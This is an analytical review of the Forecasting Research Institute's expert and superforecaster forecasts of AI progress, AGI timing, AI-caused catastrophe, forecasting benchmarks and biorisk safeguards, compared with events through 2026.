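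Nobody knows how many participants answered the question as written. The scenarios were more than three pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. titotal thinks many others probably did too. If most participants gave their own probabilities, FRI's original description may have been roughly correct by accident. The result is hard to interpret under either description because FRI can't tell from the answers which question participants were answering.

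FRI accepted the criticism and changed the wording in all three places where the report discussed the question. In the revised wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. FRI defended the question's design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a question about the panel's judgement is easier to score. Karger added that the question can get a useful answer even from someone who would call progress "rapid" whatever happened, because he can still predict what his colleagues will say.

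titotal replied that a single answer cannot separate a person's view of AI from her view of the panel. One participant might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress has an even chance and the panel will recognise it. Another might give the same answer because he thinks the panel will choose at random. titotal therefore proposed asking for people's own probabilities first and adding questions about the panel that FRI could score. That would have cost participants a little more time, but it would have given readers the figure most of them wanted.

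Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It has robots loading dishwashers by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Participants had to choose the closest of three scenarios, so those who expected much less progress would also have chosen "slow". But the scenario's description may still have led participants to treat considerable progress as the minimum.

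Karger thought the error did not greatly affect the report's conclusions, because each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report, but noted that few of the 18 questions covered overall AI progress, and that people often quote a single figure from a report. FRI later asked panelists when they expected a rapid-progress scenario to arrive, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

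### The comparison with AI company leaders

The error matters most for FRI's claim that experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. Murphy and colleagues contrast the 23% figure with several public statements. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Elon Musk of xAI had written that AI might surpass all humans by 2027 or 2028.

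Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Hassabis falls outside that range, because in August 2025 he expected something like AGI in five to ten years, possibly towards the lower end, which means 2030 at the earliest. The rapid scenario also includes robots that repair plumbing and cars that drive off-road, so an expert could agree with Amodei about intellectual work and still think the moderate scenario a better match overall.

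FRI's other comparisons are also indirect, as Murphy and colleagues partly acknowledge. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median expert expected slight growth in white-collar jobs. However, that figure is a middle estimate for six occupations, while Amodei described something that could happen. A quarter of the experts expected those jobs to shrink by more than 4%.

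The written rationales are better evidence that many panelists disagreed with the company leaders. One panelist called Anthropic's forecast that AI would soon do 90% of coding "a fantastic dud", and another noted that Musk's promises about driverless cars had repeatedly failed. Others argued that large systems take longer than four or five years to change, or that tasks AI could not yet do would hold back the rest of the economy.

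Murphy and colleagues present the panel as free from the financial incentives that may influence what industry leaders say in public. Its members have less reason to promote a company when they answer a survey. But 20 of the 76 industry participants worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel is not wholly independent of the companies whose leaders it contradicts.

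## The panel's 2026 forecasts of AGI and catastrophe, set against events

By July 2026 LEAP had completed ten waves. In the waves after the third, FRI asked panelists about AI that helps build AI, the arrival of AGI, catastrophes, and the benefits of faster progress. Few of these questions have resolved, but AI systems have already passed several levels that the median expert did not expect until 2030, which gives a first check on the panel's judgement.

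### Coding and mathematics

Wave 4 ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. FRI designed it around the idea that AI systems could speed up AI research and so cause explosive growth in AI abilities. Skill at difficult programming would be an early sign, so panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% before it published the forecasts. Todd, a panelist, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

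GPT-5.2's result came from only 15 problems. A reader of FRI's post noted that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one of them, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was five times as many as any earlier model, but earlier models had already solved three of those five.

The wave's other main questions were about companies and data centres. The median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median forecasts were for the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, and for the value of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million per employee.

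These are indirect signs of whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, looked for more direct signs inside Anthropic. It concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

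Forecasts about mathematics were also too low. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of FrontierMath's problems in 2030. Todd reports scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

In wave 2, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Todd counts OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, as an earlier success.

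One event happening after forecasters gave it a 20% chance is weak evidence against them, and other people were further off. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date was about 2054. As late as the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of it happening that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

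The proof also settles one of the cruxes from FRI's debate between people worried about AI and sceptics, though neither group had expected it to change their estimate of the risk much.

Todd finds that forecasts of AI's use and revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. He chose which forecasts to examine, so his tally may differ from the full scores that FRI plans to calculate.

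### Higher expectations of AI's impact

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI repeated a question from an earlier wave for the first time. The question, which panelists had first answered in summer 2025, was where AI would stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

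Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. But the outcome that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century. On average, experts in wave 8 gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

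About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect overall on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Experts were more pessimistic about personal life, and 68% thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### When AGI might arrive

FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is demanding because AGI would be delayed if AI lagged in even one occupation.

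The panelists forecast whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, in what year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they would. Assuming they do, the median expert's middle estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of agreement, with a middle estimate of 2047.

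FRI's headline gives 2050 as the experts' forecast for AGI, but that year is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the medians gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). If the chance rose steadily between those dates, it would pass 50% in the late 2050s.

The question also asks about the panel's judgement, like the disputed scenario question in wave 1. However, the probability of a majority is easier to interpret than a forecast of vote shares.

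Superforecasters seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did after the XPT, when they gave it a 13% chance by 2070. FRI has since changed both its definition of AGI and the group of forecasters, which may explain part of the difference.

### How long a task AI can complete

Panelists also forecast AI's "time horizon", METR's measure of how difficult a task an AI system can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the system an 80% chance of success. The AI itself usually works several times faster than the people did.

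The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already most of the increase that panelists expected for the whole year. In October, Todd still thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

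The experts' two forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The horizon would double about every seven months as it rises from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by the end of 2026, then about every three years as it rises to eight hours during 2030. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that pace, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May would have reached eight hours around October 2026.

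The same proportional increase in the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking thirty, but that beyond thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The forecasts all concern horizons in the harder range, so past growth through the easier range is a poor guide to them.

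METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, AI models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but did worse where success depends on judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of them useful.

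Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that estimates of METR's 80% horizon were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also cautions, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and vaguer goals. This difference may be why experts could expect eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but AGI only around 2050.

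### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe that AI directly caused, a danger the first waves had left out. FRI kept its earlier 10% threshold for a catastrophe. Panelists gave separate forecasts for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, similar to those in wave 1. The table gives the experts' median forecasts.

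| AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | No assumption about progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes rapid progress as increasing the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists argued in their rationales that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

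Weak regulation could both speed up AI progress and raise the risk by itself, so, as with other conditional forecasts, the difference between the columns does not isolate the effect of slowing AI down. FRI accepts that its scenarios only partially identify the added risk.

The experts' 5% forecast for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI specialists gave in the XPT. But LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure does not show that AI specialists have become less worried.

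FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of one by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as largely separate from it.

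Panelists thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Panelists most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that it would come by 2035, so the expert medians imply about a 31% chance by that year. The threshold of 50 deaths is far below the roughly 800 million in FRI's definition of a catastrophe, and a reader who sees only the term "major harm event" could easily confuse it with a catastrophe.

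The wave also covered crime and politics. Reported losses from cybercrime in the United States were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the median forecast was a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

### The export-control order that did not count

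In wave 9, the panel also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 50% chance by 2030, and the median expert gave 25% by 2028. Those who expected a restriction early pointed out that Anthropic had already chosen to withhold its Mythos model, and that new powers under the EU's AI Act would take effect in August 2026. Others expected it late because they thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI after release.

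On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. FRI ruled that this did not resolve the question, because the question covered only restrictions on a model's first release and Anthropic had already released both models.

That ruling follows the question's wording, but it shows that an official might learn little from a "no". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order forced Anthropic to withdraw the models, which returned on 1 July, and that OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. FRI had said it would watch GPT-5.6 for a restriction that met its criteria. A company that agrees to a request has arguably not faced a restriction,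 so governments could influence releases for years without the question resolving as "yes".

### Forecasts of the benefits

FRI followed its wave on risks with one on benefits, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow by 2030, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing ones from reaching patients.

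The same expert forecast that US life expectancy, now 79 years, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Rapid progress would also raise growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% over the past two decades. Developing economies would grow by close to 6%, about as fast as in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual path out of poverty.

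The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expected almost no change in life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the speed of AI progress. Panelists noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed the average either.

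### Machine forecasters and Good Judgment's objection

FRI also runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and a program generates the other half from data such as stock prices and economic statistics. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and AI systems have since answered different ones, so FRI adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty.

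In wave 5, which FRI published on 23 February 2026, panelists forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to that description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It pointed out that the blog post left out a passage from the full report in which forecasters warned that the test favours AI, because the human score dates from 2024, many questions depend on data, and AI systems get many attempts. Superforecasters were among those who made these criticisms most explicitly. Many people who gave an early date therefore thought an AI victory would mean little.

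FRI described the forecast correctly. Superforecasters did give the earliest date, and FRI noted in its blog post that forecasters disagreed about the milestone's significance. But it left out the best reasons for not making too much of the forecast, which matters for a reader who takes "bullish" as confidence in AI's judgement.

AI systems improved faster than the panel expected. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led AI by 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated that AI would match them in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. One from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on the questions from forecasting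 platforms, which no system had done before.

"Parity" here means that FRI could not detect a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy or a modest advantage on either side. FRI acknowledged this and added that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

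Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters in 2024 had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. It also suggested that AI systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench shows participants the current market price on many questions, and FRI had found a correlation of 0.994 between those prices and GPT-4.5's forecasts.

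In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much forecasters added to the prices they saw. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 on its accuracy index when given the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, and answering 50% every time would have scored 50.

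The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so the AI system's access to them doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does limit what their similar accuracy shows. On these questions, the best AI system and the best human forecasters were both slightly better than a market forecast they had already read, and no such market exists for most long-run questions about catastrophe.

A comparison with current human forecasters gives a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the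 best human forecasters, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) that he had changed his mind, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

### The AIRO dashboard

On 11 September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by language models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses the four models that score highest on an index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family, and reports their median forecast. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. FRI can ask the models many more questions than people would tolerate and update the answers as events unfold.

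The table compares AIRO's first forecasts with those of LEAP's median expert on similar questions.

| Catastrophe | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AIRO, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models gave higher probabilities on every question, and most of the difference is in the AI forecasts. Subtracting the 2050 forecasts for AI from those for any cause leaves roughly 2.2% for the experts and 2.5% for AIRO. AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 are slightly higher than the experts' forecasts for a world of rapid progress. The models' forecasts may be higher because they assume faster progress, although their figure for 2030 is less than half the experts' rapid-progress forecast.

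The four models' forecasts did not agree closely. Opus 5 put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1.5%, lower than the median expert did, while GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5%. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share errors that a median cannot remove. Their training text may also include earlier surveys of AI risk, in which case their forecasts partly repeat human ones.

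FRI trusts AIRO mainly because AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench. But a good short-run record, whether for AI systems or superforecasters, is little evidence that their forecasts about 2100 are accurate.

They may be especially bad at forecasting AI progress. Alexander, who spoke to FRI staff before writing in November 2026, says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. AIRO's forecasts depend on AI progress. When each model assumed that the leading AI system's capability in six months would match the 75th percentile of that model's forecast, its estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

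Policymakers would also want forecasts of what a policy would do, and FRI's launch paper includes some preliminary ones. According to Alexander, FRI tested language models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought the models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. FRI is now studying forecasts of cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

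## The biosecurity panel and its forecasts of what safeguards would do

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by FRI in July 2025, Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause a deadly epidemic. They also asked how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, might raise that likelihood, and how much two safeguard policies might lower it again.

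### Who took part and what they forecast

Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. That death toll is far below FRI's threshold for a catastrophe, and the date is much earlier than in the XPT's questions about 2100.

FRI looked for experts among the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a consortium of engineering biologists, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. According to an FRI memo on the study, 78% of the experts had a doctorate. About 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only in biosecurity, and 17% only in laboratory biology.

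FRI invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and only about 3% completed the survey. People who already thought the subject important were probably more willing to give it that much time. The study is therefore better evidence of what interested specialists believe than of what biologists in general do.

The median expert put the probability of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. If that were the risk every year, there would be about one epidemic every 330 years. FRI then described 13 capabilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked the experts for a new estimate assuming each one. Several of these capabilities raised the median expert's forecast to about 1.5%, or one epidemic every 67 years.

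### The virology test

One of these conditions was a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the questions include images. Developers sometimes report results only for the other 107, so two published scores may not be comparable.

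FRI's threshold was the score of the best of five teams of virologists. The median participant did not expect AI to reach it until after 2030. FRI then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI systems with the teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025. FRI thinks AI had probably also met another of the 13 conditions by doing well on long written questions about biological threats.

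The experts' original numbers imply that they would be very surprised by the result. An expert who gives a 0.3% chance of an epidemic overall, and 1.5% if AI reaches the threshold by early 2026, can consistently give at most a 20% chance of AI reaching it by then, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Such an expert should raise the forecast fivefold, to 1.5%, on learning that AI had reached the threshold, though the experts' actual forecast had not necessarily changed to that figure.

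But when AI passes a test five years earlier than someone expected, they may conclude either that AI is more dangerous than they thought or that the test is easier than it looked. FRI surveyed a second group of forecasters some months later, after publishing the o3 result. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the second survey used a broader definition that also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups were different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update, but it suggests that 1.5% poorly describes what forecasters believed once the condition had been met.

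### Two safeguards

For the policy questions, FRI gave participants two scenarios, one in which AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make live influenza virus and one in which it had enabled 50%. Participants forecast the risk in each scenario, then forecast it again assuming that two safeguards were in place.

Under one safeguard, governments would require the most advanced AI models to be proprietary, meaning that developers could not publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers would also protect these models against jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Under the other safeguard, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to check who their customers are and screen orders for suspicious requests.

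| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, a fall of 0.85 percentage points or 68%. It may be more useful to compare this fall with the 0.95 points that AI had added to the original 0.3%, of which the safeguards remove about 89%. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the reduction would save an average of at least 850 lives a year. These figures come from group medians, so individual participants' reductions could differ.

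The combined forecast does not show how much each safeguard contributes. If the two worked independently and each stopped two thirds of the added danger, one ninth of it would get past both, and the risk would be about 0.41%. The risk could be the same if one safeguard provided nearly all of the reduction and the other almost none. A government that could afford to enforce only one would need the separate forecasts to choose between them.

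The first safeguard is also more demanding than some summaries suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes it in the key findings as companies "implementing anti-jailbreaking measures", and mentions the requirement for closed weights only further down. Companies could improve their protection against jailbreaking by themselves, but a ban on publishing the weights of advanced models would need a law, and many developers would oppose it. A reader who sees only the short version could think that 0.4% is easier to reach than it is.

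Mandatory screening would also be new. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes screening in the United States as largely voluntary for decades, with no binding enforcement. The Biden administration made federal research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen, and an executive order under Trump emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. Neither goes as far as the legal requirement across the major economies that FRI asked participants to assume.

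In the table, the median expert thought an epidemic slightly less likely if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus than if AI had merely matched virologists on a written test, even though the first condition sounds far more alarming. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, since a high test score could be a sign of abilities well beyond influenza. But the experts may have meant only that AI could make the risk several times higher, without distinguishing much between scenarios. If so, the difference between 1.25% and 0.4% is probably meaningful, but the forecasts are not precise to a second digit.

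### Agreement between experts and superforecasters

FRI reports that the superforecasters and experts gave similar estimates of how AI would change the risk. Both groups also thought the safeguards could remove most of the added danger. By contrast, Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the XPT gave lower probabilities than biorisk experts for both catastrophe and extinction. The one exception was a catastrophe from natural pathogens, which superforecasters put at 1% and the experts at 0.85%.

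Officials who found the XPT's two sets of numbers hard to use might welcome this agreement, because they would not have to choose between the groups. The agreement is weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate, since both groups expected AI to reach the risky capabilities around 2030 or later, and both were wrong about the virology test by at least five years. Only 22 superforecasters took part, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

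### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether beginners could use an AI model's answers at a laboratory bench, which written tests of the model's virology knowledge cannot show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that represent parts of the work of constructing a virus. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters switched off.

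Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three of the trial's core tasks, as did four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%). Participants with AI did get further through most of the individual steps. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

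So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 than against any effect at all. Participants also received the materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

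FRI had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before they saw it. The table gives their median forecasts for the share of people completing all three core tasks, as reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
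| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate, although they too expected AI to double the success rate. Virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. As in the XPT's forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture, the group that expected less change was more accurate. But the groups were small, and none of the differences FRI tested between them was statistically significant.

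Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's result and forecast the risk of an outbreak again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small given how badly most of them had misjudged the trial, but it is reasonable if they thought novices working alone were only a small part of the danger. FRI's definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes laboratory accidents, about which the trial provides little evidence.

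Individual forecasts varied widely around the median. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range was much narrower in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some may have moved their forecasts towards the group's without learning anything new about the risk.

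FRI also asked what forecasters would think if a later trial found a larger effect. Their median forecast for an outbreak was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, and 1.3% if half of participants succeeded. The second figure is almost the same as the 2025 panel's forecast of 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The conditions are not equivalent, since someone who passes three separate tasks may still be unable to complete a whole project. But the similar answers from two different groups are some reassurance that these forecasts reflect more than the wording of the questions.

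Such a result may come soon, although the forecasters, after learning the trial's outcome, expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a reason to think these numbers are too low. Their team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes and gave better answers to poorly written questions. The team tested only the models' advice and did not repeat the laboratory work, so these findings don't show that novices would now succeed. But they weaken the argument that the only obstacle was a lack of practical skill, which no chatbot can teach.

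Trials of this kind also go out of date quickly. Writing for METR (2026), a researcher who co-authored both the trial and FRI's 2025 study points out that companies released four new leading models during the trial. He proposes running a new trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, but he thinks a shortage of people able to organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. He also found it useful to have predictions on record beforehand, because they showed that the result had surprised most experts.

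### What a forecast of a policy's effect can show

The 0.4% forecast is an opinion about causes, and it can't be scored directly against outcomes because it compares a world with the safeguards to one without them. At most one of those worlds will exist in 2028, and quite possibly neither will.

Even if governments adopted both safeguards, we would learn almost nothing from a single year about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk with both safeguards at 0.4%, and another thinks the safeguards are useless and leaves it at 1.25%. A year without an epidemic would favour the first person's forecast by a factor of only 0.996 / 0.9875, or about 1.009. If conditions stayed the same, it would take roughly 270 such years to favour that forecast by ten to one.

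The difference between the two forecasts may also reflect more than the effect of the safeguards. By holding AI's abilities fixed, FRI avoided one common problem with conditional forecasts, that governments may act because a threat has grown. But if every major economy screened DNA orders, those countries would probably be more careful about biosecurity in other ways too, and participants may have given the safeguards credit for that. They may also have assumed that everyone would obey the rules. And because they had already given 0.3% as the ordinary level of risk, they may have seen it as the natural figure to return to when asked about a solution.

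The scenario is slightly puzzling because, if AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, it isn't clear what safeguards on AI models could still prevent. Some participants may have assumed that the safeguards would stop people from using an ability the models had, and others that the knowledge was already widespread and only DNA screening could help. If so, the two groups were forecasting the effects of different policies.

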